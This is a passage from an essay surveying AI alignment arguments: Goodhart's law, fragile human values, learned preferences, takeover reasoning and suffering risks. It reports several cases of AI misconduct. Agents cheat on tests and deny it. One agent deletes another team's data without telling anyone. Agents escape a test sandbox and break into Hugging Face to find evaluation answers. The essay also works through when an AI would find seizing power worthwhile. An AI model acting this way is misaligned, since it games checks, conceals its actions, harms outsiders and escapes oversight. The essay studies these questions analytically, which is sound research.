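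El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is merely useless and strong when it does harm. In the first row of the table, G levels off at about 0.99 if the errors are small, so further optimisation is useless but harmless. The third row shows the strong law. A poor option needs a bigger error than a good one to reach the top, and under a power law, errors that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by more. Among the top options, the ones with the highest scores are therefore often the worst.

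Even a high correlation between the measure M and the goal G doesn't necessarily make it safe to select the options that score highest on M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to choose from a smaller group than the top 49% of options ranked by M. Safely choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimated how addictive its content was. Across 100,000 versions of the system, M and G had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score on M scored 986 on G, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as strong evidence about real systems.

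These results help to distinguish an empty future from a bad one. In the third row, an optimiser that pushes M as high as possible does no better or worse than chance on average. For a superintelligence choosing among all the ways to arrange matter, a random outcome would presumably be almost worthless, such as a galaxy full of paperclips or rubble. The outcome can be far worse than chance only if the errors are related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have errors with heavier tails. The most overrated options are then the worst ones, and the expected value of G falls without limit. A sign flip, which makes a system minimise what it was meant to maximise, would be an extreme case of errors related to the goal.

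The first four results assume that G and ξ are independent. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which reaches a similar conclusion about tails, finds this assumption implausible because a proxy usually behaves differently in different situations. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in two cases. When G and ξ are both normal and G varies more than the error does, G still grows without limit as selection gets stricter, which they call benign. In the other case, G can't fall below zero and low values of G tend to come with large errors. Stricter selection then drives G toward zero, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail. So thin tails don't guarantee safety when the error depends on the goal. How serious Goodhart's law is for human values depends on facts about V and its proxies that nobody has measured.

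### From lost value to extinction

A future could be worthless without everyone dying, so extinction needs a separate argument. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out a four-premise argument for the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme," will lead to human extinction. They call this hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law.

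1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An unrestrained optimiser with a mis-specified goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can alter almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People might also resist, which could give the optimiser a reason to kill them first.
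4. Restrictions on the optimiser's actions will fail by default if it is powerful enough.

Kovarik and his co-authors don't say whether the law is true. They call their version weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. The amount of optimisation that would be lethal might differ from goal to goal, and might be more than any real system could achieve. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger could therefore accept the law.

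The argument also requires the error in the goal to leave out human survival or let something else outweigh it. Imperfect specification might make such errors likely, but it doesn't guarantee them. The mind without boredom, for example, has a mis-specified goal but still values human life, so it might avoid any disruption that would kill people.

Kovarik and colleagues also ask what a mathematical model would need to include to test the argument. The model couldn't treat people and their happiness as basic ingredients, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. It would also need an optimiser that can dismantle nearly everything around it, and some outcomes that represent extinction. The budget example has none of these features, since its third good is just a number and none of its outcomes represents extinction. The model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use also lacks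 them, so their theorem provides evidence about lost value but little about extinction. A model with all the necessary features may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it, and experiments might require building the dangerous systems. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk even if it is real, though researchers might still learn something by studying parts of the problem separately.

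### How wrong "slightly wrong" has to be

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, isn't convinced that a small error in an AI's values would destroy the future. She notes that the usual examples leave out a whole value, such as consciousness. She expects an AI that learned its values from data to make milder mistakes, just as a system trained to draw faces rarely leaves out the nostrils.

The budget example supports her distinction. Suppose V is the sum of logarithms and the proxy includes the third good at half its proper weight. The optimiser then spends 3.6 on each of the first two goods and 1.8 on the third, and the result is as good as an evenly divided budget of 8.57. Even if the proxy gives the third good a tenth of its proper weight, the result is as good as an evenly divided budget of 5.97. Leaving the good out entirely reduced that figure to 1.76. Diminishing returns make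 omissions disastrous here, but they also limit the damage from wrong weights, because the optimiser gains a lot from the first few units of anything its proxy includes.

An AI could also weight happiness correctly but have a slightly mistaken idea of what it is. If something easy to make fits that idea better than real happiness does, a powerful optimiser will produce that instead, with the same effect as leaving happiness out of its goal. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether an AI's errors would be more like wrong weights or wrong concepts.

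Grace also questions the assumption that an AI would suddenly take over the world and lock in its values forever. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting them, and the outcome would depend on whether the corrections kept pace. Laws and social pressure already partly restrain corporations and political processes that don't share most people's values. Even if people lost the ability to make corrections, the AI's values might by then be good enough to produce a future we would call wonderful, though not the best one possible. Grace regards these as empirical questions about the size and speed of different effects. Her argument is weakest for a superintelligence that soon becomes able to stop people from correcting it.

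### What an argument about AI takeover needs

For Carlsmith, fragility means that if any two value systems differ even slightly, a future intensely optimised for one will be worth little by the standards of the other. He separates this from the question of whether different people would agree after enough reflection, since they might all converge on values that are still fragile.

He thinks that the paperclip maximiser makes the fragility of human values look more certain than it is. Paperclips have almost nothing to do with human values, so even weak optimisation for paperclips would produce little that people care about. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of honesty or helpfulness might behave well in most situations, and it is less clear how much optimisation it would take for the distortion to cause a disaster. The paperclip maximiser also always wants more resources and cares about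 the distant future as much as the present, while a real AI might do neither.

Having many AIs in charge wouldn't necessarily help. They might divide the universe among themselves and each fill its share with paperclips, staples or drawing pins. Carlsmith hasn't seen a strong explanation for the common expectation that a balance of power would produce something better, even if none of the AIs shared human values. An AI that cares to some degree about other agents getting what they want might be an exception, because it could preserve much of what people value without sharing their values.

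According to Carlsmith, the fragility of human values matters most to what an AI would do with the world after taking over, and much less to whether it would try if taking over were very easy. An AI that expected a human-run world to give it 99% of what it wanted might still take over to get the last 1%. Even an AI with excellent values might do so, unless those values included an objection to seizing power.

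When a takeover is risky, fragility matters in a different way, because the AI has to weigh the gamble against a world run by people. Suppose it rates a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at 0, and has no other objection to trying. If it rates the human-run world at 0.99, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 99% chance of success. If its values are fragile with respect to ours, it might rate that world at 0.05, and any chance above 5% would be enough. Carlsmith suggests that people could make an attempt less attractive by credibly committing to share power, so that the AI could expect to get a reasonable amount of what it wants without a takeover.

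## Whether learning from human data solves the problem

Whether an AI would get weights or whole concepts wrong depends on how it acquires its values. Nobody writes V down for today's language models. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of human writing. Predicting how a widow will answer a letter of condolence takes some grasp of what people care about, so the network learns that too. After this stage, called pretraining, it can continue either a sermon or a fraudulent sales pitch.

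Further training favours some of these voices over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from what it would have written after pretraining. Sometimes another AI compares the answers instead. Developers also reward the language model for completing tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

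Value learning means getting an AI to work out what people value from evidence instead of from a list. It removes the need for a short description of those values. But the learned score is still a proxy for them, so Goodhart's law applies, and a model may earn high scores for reasons its developers didn't intend.

### Whether a clever machine would know what was meant

Years before these models existed, Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued against the idea that a superintelligence told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. He thought it contradictory that a machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and yet believe that benevolence could mean forcing something on people violently against their will, when we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this.

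To Loosemore, the scenario seemed to assume an AI designed to store its knowledge as clear-cut statements and treat its own conclusions as final. He argued that a real AI would know that its concepts were vague and that its designers could have made mistakes, so it would take the programmers' horror at the drip as a sign of a fault. He preferred designs in which many weak constraints act together and no single goal can override the context. He noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of the rigid kind, and that the roughly seven billion people alive were examples of the flexible kind.

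He was right that capable AI doesn't have to be a list of logical statements. But an AI that doubts a plan has reason to check it against its own goal, which may not be the goal its programmers had in mind. For example, a pleasure maximiser would check whether drips really produce the most pleasure. It would take its programmers' horror into account only if its goal already referred to their wishes or if they could stop it.

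Loosemore also discussed a machine that checks its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to ask before acting would rewire them without asking first. That depends on whether the machine is designed with a rule to ask first, which limits what it may do now, or with a goal of maximising approval, which gives it a reason to manufacture approval.

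In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala accepted much of the criticism. He imagined a programmer giving an AI increasingly hard requests, from stacking blocks to writing a sonnet and discussing its first line. Each request depends on context that the programmer leaves unstated. An AI that ignored enough context to interpret "make people happy" as an instruction to put them on dopamine drips would have failed long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

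Sotala then separated two claims that he thought Muehlhauser and Helm had conflated in their genie examples. The indifference thesis holds that an AI can harm people without any hostility because it doesn't care about something they care about, as people harm ants when they build houses over their nests. The difficulty thesis holds that even very careful developers may fail to make an AI care about human values in the right way. The genie examples support only the indifference thesis. Indifference is enough for an AI to harm people as a side effect, but how likely an AI is to be indifferent depends on whether the difficulty thesis is true.

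Sotala once believed a strong form of the difficulty thesis. He adopted a weaker form after learning that a program trained on a fairly simple task, such as judging whether English sentences are valid, builds a rich internal picture of the world as a side effect. He still thought human values might be harder to learn and internalise than most concepts, because an AI could learn them from examples and then extend them to new situations in ways that people would reject.

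Learning from human examples might fail because the examples leave out something that people get from empathy. Sotala had met someone without emotional empathy who believed until quite late in life that people cried as a strategy for getting sympathy, yet who was socially successful the whole time, even charismatic. It might also fail because many people may behave decently only because others hold them to account, and an AI might learn to do the same until it was too powerful to punish. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought instead that an AI taught consistently while it grew to human-level intelligence would very probably end up with human values. Sotala expected that bright, cautious people would probably solve the problem.

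### Learning faces and learning values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared learning values with learning faces. A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. But almost none of the machine-generated faces on one website looked structurally odd to Grace, even though nobody had specified them by hand. She suspected that worries about omissions dated from 2009, when the plan for giving AI values seemed closer to writing them down.

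She uses *d* for the distance between an AI's values and the human values it was meant to learn. Developers don't need to make *d* zero, because people's values also differ from one another. More data should make *d* smaller. But if an AI understands it is in training and only pretends to have the right values, *d* could be almost anything.

The comparison is less reassuring for a powerful optimiser, because a face generator produces faces like those it has seen, while an optimiser with a learned version of V would search for whatever outcome scored highest. When programmers searched for images that maximised an image recogniser's score, they got nightmarish pictures, even when the recogniser worked well on ordinary photographs.

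An AI could, however, generate plans of the kind a decent person might make and choose among them, rather than search for the plan with the highest score. The RLHF penalty for straying from pretraining has a mild effect of this sort. This approach has trouble with tasks that no ordinary plan would accomplish, because a penalty strict enough to rule out every bizarre plan might also rule out the unusual ones that people want.

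### Understanding values and acting on them

By 2023 the language model GPT-4 could answer moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) took this as evidence that value identification was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had thought. Value identification, a part of alignment, means producing a function that judges how good any outcome is about as well as an ordinary person could. An AI that understood human values might still be useless for this, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, so developers might soon use a model's answers as the function. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cared about people.

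Yudkowsky replied that all the detail in human values has to get into an AI's preferences, and that this is harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He later repeated the point in his 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In his view, better prediction helps with alignment about as much as smoother ball bearings help with building a perpetual motion machine.

Readers tried to find out where the two really disagreed. One suggested that a program could now refer to human values very briefly, by telling an AI to ask GPT what is good. A critic answered that telling it to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up would be just as brief. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, can follow an AI's whole train of thought at the speed the AI thinks.

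A more technical reply uses the conditional complexity K(V | m), the number of bits needed to specify human values V given the AI's world model *m*. As the model improves, V becomes easier to specify, but so do other goals. Suppose that V takes 50 bits, that a rival goal such as "whatever the raters will approve" takes 40, and that both lead to the same behaviour in training. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, the rival is about 1,000 (2^10) times as likely as V. A better world model might reduce the lengths to 20 and 10 bits, but the ratio would stay the same because the gap would still be 10 bits. Nobody has measured these lengths for a real AI, and the rival could turn out to need more bits than V. Real training also may not favour simple goals so neatly.

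It is also hard in practice to tell whether a model cares about what people want or only understands it. GPT-4 could describe what users wanted, and it also acted on it. Some participants asked what evidence could show that a model merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that many people writing about AI safety around 2015 had expected an AI to follow its stated goal rigidly, and that language models mostly don't.

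### What the older texts predicted

The older texts support part of each side's account. Several that Barnett quotes treat specifying values as a hard problem in itself. Arbital called complexity of value a central difficulty of value identification. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task." In a 2017 talk he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic, and the first cause he gave for the flood was a goal that left out other things Mickey cared about.

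Yet the same researchers distinguished knowing what people value from caring about it well before GPT-4. The institute's technical agenda warned that developers would have to build a system not only to figure out the intended goals but also to pursue them. It pointed out that people don't start to abhor contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Rob Bensinger, another colleague, described a superintelligence that fully understands human values and still follows the faulty goal its programmers gave it.

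These authors also discussed learned values. The agenda recommended value learning, on the grounds that nobody can write a rule for recognising cats but a program can learn one. Yudkowsky's old example of a galaxy covered in smiley faces also involved a trained network. Loosemore quotes him as saying that even a million training pictures might not teach the network to exclude every tiny molecular smiley the AI could make.

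Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people in general science. One reviewer of Barnett's essay recalled thinking in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that by then it would be too late. Language models can do this without being superintelligent, but they are weaker evidence about whether an AI will keep acting on those values once it is much more powerful.

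### The case for alien preferences

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs preferences quite unlike ours. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, summarises their argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high-scoring behaviour in training.
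2. What such an AI wants most will be a world that is basically worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will be able to take over the world and get what it wants most.

The book's main analogy is with evolution. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours survival and reproduction would have struggled to predict that people would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Similarly, developers may be unable to predict what an AI will pursue once it has more power. The book predicts that whatever the AI pursues, everyone will die as a side effect.

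Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that almost no evidence supports this theory. They co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work their critics say will destroy the world. The book's online appendix lists cases that its authors think the theory predicts, including a model that resorted to blackmail, a chatbot that praised Hitler and a chatbot that flattered its users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human.

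They also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection could change only the genome, which doesn't contain what an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like a person's upbringing. For example, someone who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

This is a serious problem for the analogy, but it doesn't settle how a network would behave in unfamiliar situations. Developers can directly adjust a network's connections to shape its behaviour on the examples they use, but two networks that behave identically on those examples could still behave differently in other situations. Human-like motives might not be safe either. One reader pointed out that a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

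Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour in AI models, because developers trained for it and many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's home-made biscuits could likewise be part of a plot to poison the office, but you would need a specific reason to think so. Carlsmith similarly argues that people who count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. That seems fair, but no model has yet had an easy opportunity to take over the world, so neither kind of evidence covers the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

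### How human-like an AI has to be

Carlsmith isn't sure that AIs will have alien drives. Pretraining gives a model human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which later training can build on, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to build on. When today's models deceive people or resist being switched off, they usually seem to be trying to finish a task or serve some other goal people can recognise. Even so, he thinks the motives of future AIs may well be strange, and he found some published records of models' reasoning creepy.

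His main reply is that an AI with strange motives could still be safe. He accepts that human values are fragile under extreme optimisation, but argues that developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. This leaves more room for error than building one they would trust to run the universe. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable in everyday use even if it disagrees with people about some strange pictures.

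The refusal would have to work like a rule about actions. An AI that simply won't lie refuses any action that involves lying, even if one lie now would prevent it from telling five later. An AI that minimised the total number of lies would tell the one lie to prevent the five. Loosemore's rule that a machine must ask before acting has the same structure as the rule against lying. The AI might still have some desire for power, as long as its aversion to seizing power was stronger and its opportunities to do so were limited.

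Useful AIs will sometimes have to pursue long-term results, though, and the rules will then block some ways of achieving them. An AI told to make money legally, for example, will pass up a profitable crime only if it is motivated strongly enough to obey the law. It may also find a plan that technically obeys the rule but does the same damage as breaking it. Carlsmith says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous."

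### How often present systems cheat

Tests of current models give some idea of how well they follow people's intentions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

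The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although all these companies use broadly similar methods. Learning from human data therefore doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But a low rate doesn't show why a model behaves well. The model might have the goal of doing the job properly, or its training might have discouraged only the particular tricks that the scenarios allow. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

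Rates of cheating also depend heavily on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without an example to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no examples, cheating was more common among agents that had earlier seen it succeed (70%) than among those that hadn't (32%). A model's score on a test is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave among different agents. Research on emergent misalignment examines whether learning to cheat can make a model harmful more generally.

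Most of this cheating hurts nobody, but one of Gray Swan's cases is a small example of by-product harm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The other team's loss was a side effect of freeing the space and did not help the agent.

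Similar things may be happening outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, and an AI classifier labelled 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show how often agents cause damage, because people rarely post when nothing goes wrong.

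### The July 2026 break-in

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

If the agents wanted only the answers, this was by-product harm, because damaging the company gained them nothing. Under the test that Ward and colleagues propose, though, the break-in was a means rather than a side effect, since agents that already had the answers would have had no reason to break in. The same would hold if they wanted other information about the evaluation, such as how it was scored. The case shows that AI agents trained on human data can harm outsiders in pursuit of something as mundane as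 a good test result. That motive isn't especially alien, since students sometimes cheat for the same reason.

The break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction or suffering. It killed nobody, and it can't show whether an AI would find killing people worthwhile. If the agents realised that Hugging Face would object, they understood what people wanted and didn't care enough to act on it. Otherwise, a better understanding of people might have been enough to stop them.

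## Why the opposite of human values is thought easier to avoid

The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have had nothing against the company. Many alignment theorists expect the same of most misaligned AIs, because a goal of hurting people would be no easier to instil by accident than a goal of helping them. According to *Complexity of value*, a page on the old wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, a future devoid of value wouldn't necessarily be full of deliberate evil and might be "just a dull, boring loss". People who say that −V is easy to avoid may have any of four claims in mind:

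1. A program that computes −V is about as long as one that computes V.
2. A goal chosen without reference to V will almost certainly not be −V.
3. Vast suffering occurs in far more possible outcomes than the one that −V ranks highest.
4. Forbidding suffering takes a definition of suffering, not a full account of human values.

These claims don't all support the same conclusion. A future can be horrific without being the worst one possible, so an AI could optimise for something far from −V and still cause an s-risk.

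### Reversing V

Anyone with a program for V can turn it into a program for −V by adding an instruction to multiply the result by −1. If that instruction is *c* bits long, then

K(−V) ≤ K(V) + c

Negating −V gives V again, so the two complexities differ by at most *c*. If V takes a million bits and *c* is 20, −V takes between 999,980 and 1,000,020. The size of *c* depends on the programming language. It is small in any ordinary language, because a minus sign adds little code. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone could design a language in which one favoured object has a tiny program and everything else has an enormous one.

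It follows that developers whose methods are too crude to specify V can't specify −V either, and that anyone precise enough to build the worst possible world could have built the best one. This gives some protection against accidents, but none against a sadist with precise tools, because the length of a goal's description doesn't affect who might want it.

V and −V are close together, because K(−V | V), the extra information needed to get −V from V, is at most about *c*. An AI that already contains V is therefore only a few bits from −V, which is why some errors in an attempt at alignment could be so dangerous.

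Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can also be hard to tell from evidence whether someone holds a set of values or its opposite. Suppose an AI can predict everything a woman will do and has to work out what she values. It must divide her behaviour into a set of desires and a way of acting on them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. If she always orders soup, she may like soup and choose well, or she may hate soup and reliably choose whatever she likes least. Reversing both the desires and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged, and the reversed explanation is hardly longer than the original. An AI that prefers simple explanations therefore has almost no reason to choose one over the other.

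Simpler still, she might want nothing and just happen to act as she does, or she might want to do exactly what she does at every moment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than these because it would have to include all the ways people fail to get what they want. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

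They conclude that an AI needs assumptions it can't get from observation alone. One could be that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. People seem to make similar assumptions about one another, since they often agree about who is being irrational. An AI that assumes this is unlikely to conclude that everyone loves agony and is bad at finding it. But a preference for simplicity won't supply the assumption, so it has to come from somewhere else.

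### The odds of hitting −V by chance

To estimate how likely a random goal is to be −V, theorists need a prior, meaning a probability for each goal before any evidence comes in. A length-based prior halves the probability for each extra bit:

P(goal) ≈ 2^(−K(goal))

This is like writing a program by tossing a coin for every bit. A goal that takes 200 bits has a probability of 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61. Drawing a trillion goals every second since the universe began would give about a 3 in 10^31 chance of ever drawing that one. V and −V would presumably need far more than 200 bits, which is only 25 characters of plain text. A goal of 50 bits, perhaps something like counting a simple shape, would be about 10^45 times as likely as the 200-bit goal.

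On this prior, a random goal is almost certain to be neither V nor −V. But nobody draws an AI's goals at random. Developers are trying to get something like V, which makes such a goal more likely by an unknown amount, and hardly anyone is trying to get −V.

The prior also depends on the language in which the goal is written. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an object's complexities in two languages differ by a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large. A network trained on human writing may act as a language in which human concerns have short descriptions. If −V takes only 20 more bits to specify once the network has its model of the world, the prior gives it a probability of about one in a million. If the AI already has V as its goal and reversing it takes 10 bits, the probability is about one in a thousand. These lengths are made up, but they show that the probability of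 the same goal can rise from 10^−61 to 10^−3.

An AI that openly pursued −V would score terribly from the start of training, so further training would change it. The goal could survive if the AI concealed it, or if a mistake made terrible behaviour score well. The chance of getting −V therefore depends much more on how likely such mistakes are than on how many bits −V takes to specify.

### Vast suffering without −V

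In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls a risk "hyperexistential" if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He thinks such outcomes are "a much smaller target" than ordinary extinction because most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people, while a fate worse than death requires an AI that specifically aims for or identifies some of the worst outcomes.

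That may be true of what AIs aim at, but the target is larger if it includes everything they might cause. The top outcome under −V would devote all available matter to whatever is worst by human values, whereas torment for a tiny fraction of all minds could be enough for an s-risk. The other minds could be happy, bored or not exist at all, in any combination, so futures of this kind vastly outnumber the single worst one.

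*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes several ways an AI might cause suffering on this scale while pursuing an unrelated goal. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) similarly warns that futures without humans could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

Still, counting outcomes is a poor way to estimate their probability. Most ways of arranging a galaxy's atoms produce gas or rubble, so a simple count would imply that the future will almost certainly contain no minds. But an optimiser doesn't arrange atoms at random, so the probability of suffering depends on what it has reason to build and whether those things can suffer.

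### Many requirements for a good future, one for a bad one

Gloor argues that it is easier to avoid a set of bad outcomes than to reach one highly specific good one. He lists what would have to go right for an AI to bring about a utopia, short of good luck:

- The right people would have to build the AI that gains a decisive advantage over its rivals.
- They would have to know how to give an AI values, or how to make it learn them.
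- They would need a satisfactory description of those values, or a procedure for finding one.
- They might also have to get decision theory right, meaning the rules by which the AI chooses its actions, and guard against many failures that are hard to foresee.

If four things each had an independent 70% chance of going right, all four would go right only 24% of the time. The good future itself also has many requirements. It might need happiness, freedom, friendship, variety and justice together, whereas endless agony could make a future terrible whatever else it contained.

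This contrast shows that a very good future is hard to reach, but not that a very bad one is easy to avoid. It might even suggest the opposite, because avoiding disaster also requires many things to go right. If any one of ten independent problems could produce a terrible future, and each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 60%.

Gloor's claim is more plausible if most failures are mild. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives some support for this: it puts humanity's chance of surviving the century at over 80%, but the expected value of a surviving civilisation's future at less than 10% of the best feasible one. If so, there is a wide range of disappointing futures between utopia and hell, and an AI that failed to produce utopia could easily avoid producing hell too. Gloor's claim is also more plausible if terrible futures share a feature that developers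 could work to prevent. Gloor suggests suffering, and proposes "fail-safe" measures that would make an AI cause less of it even if people lost control.

### What a ban on suffering would need

A ban on creating suffering could leave out nearly everything in V. It could be written without specifying what makes a friendship good, how much a Bach fugue is worth or whether people should keep their capacity for boredom. However, it wouldn't cover death or the loss of a good future.

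*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a broader case for prohibitions. It argues that people's preferences are inexhaustible and depend on context, while the things they reject form a finite list that a learner can eventually complete. It compares a well-aligned model to a chess grandmaster, who wins by not losing. As evidence, it cites language models that do surprisingly well after training only on what not to do.

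The chess comparison leaves out the difficulty of defining what to avoid, because the rules of chess specify exactly what counts as losing. Yudkowsky's burning building example suggests that a list that prohibits bad events one at a time can go on for ever. A ban on suffering might avoid this by covering a whole class of events, but only if someone can define the class. Success with chatbots is also weak evidence about a powerful optimiser, which would search far more widely for plans that the list doesn't prohibit.

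Nobody has a definition of suffering that would settle whether a given program feels pain, and we may not be able to tell from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. So a robot that earns between 0 and 10 points a minute during a fixed shift has reason to behave exactly like one that loses between 0 and 10, even though an observer might describe the first as rewarded and the second as punished.

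A faulty ban on suffering may still do less damage than a faulty goal. An AI that maximises a mistaken idea of happiness will search for whatever fits that idea best. An indifferent AI under a faulty ban has no reason to search for suffering, and would exploit a gap only if the suffering was useful. For example, if pain made worker programs more efficient, the AI might use a form of pain that the ban had missed.

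Carlsmith's case for AIs that follow instructions rests on a similar hope, and he is more confident of it for AIs of intermediate ability.

### Whether suffering is simpler than value

A definition of suffering might be much shorter than a definition of everything good. Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, observes that many people think the best things in life are complex mixtures of meaning, friendship, love, beauty and happiness. They often also think extreme pain is simple and extremely bad. Chi argues that if they are right, suffering may take much less energy to produce than anything of comparable value, and the worst futures could be much worse than the best ones are good.

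Chi gives two further reasons to expect this imbalance. First, some people think that the worst suffering is worse than the best happiness is good, while few think the reverse, so anyone who is unsure should lean a little toward the first view. Second, when it comes to preferences, it seems pointless to create people who crave green cubes just to give them green cubes, but bad to create such people and deny them the cubes.

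A commenter objected that bad things look just as complex as good ones, because hostility is the opposite of friendship and hate is the opposite of love. A program that simulated two robots as recognisable enemies might be no shorter than one that simulated them as friends. The objection is correct about V and −V as wholes, which differ only by a minus sign. Another commenter replied that complex evils exist, but so does a simple one, extreme suffering, which nearly everyone agrees can be extremely bad. Nothing equally simple is as widely agreed to be good. Many people would value a man's joy in his marriage less if his wife was deceiving him, but hardly anyone would consider his agony less bad because it rested on a false belief.

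The opposite of human values can be as complex as human values, even if one of the things it ranks highly, such as pain, is simple. A complete ranking of evils would have to compare injustice with loneliness, and both with the loss of every work of art, but an AI wouldn't need that ranking to cause pain on a vast scale.

The inference from simplicity to low energy use is weaker. Chi says that people commonly define complexity by the amount of computation involved, which would translate directly into energy. But Kolmogorov complexity, the measure behind the complexity of value, measures the length of a program, not the computation needed to run it. A short program can compute digits of pi forever, and a long list of requirements for a good life might add almost nothing to the energy used.

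Gloor offered a better reason in a comment on Chi's post. Many people want contact with reality, including friends who exist when they aren't looking and have memories and choices of their own. That limits how densely a utopia can pack minds. A dystopia has no such limit, since it can be solitary, repetitive and fake without being any less horrible. Suppose a star could support 10^25 tormented minds or 10^24 flourishing ones. If each tormented life was as bad as each flourishing life was good, a gamble between the two futures would break even only if the good one was ten times as likely as the bad one.

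One reader pointed out that how bad things could get is a different question from how bad they are likely to get. Chi agreed and said the argument concerned only the range of possible futures.

### The case for symmetry between pleasure and pain

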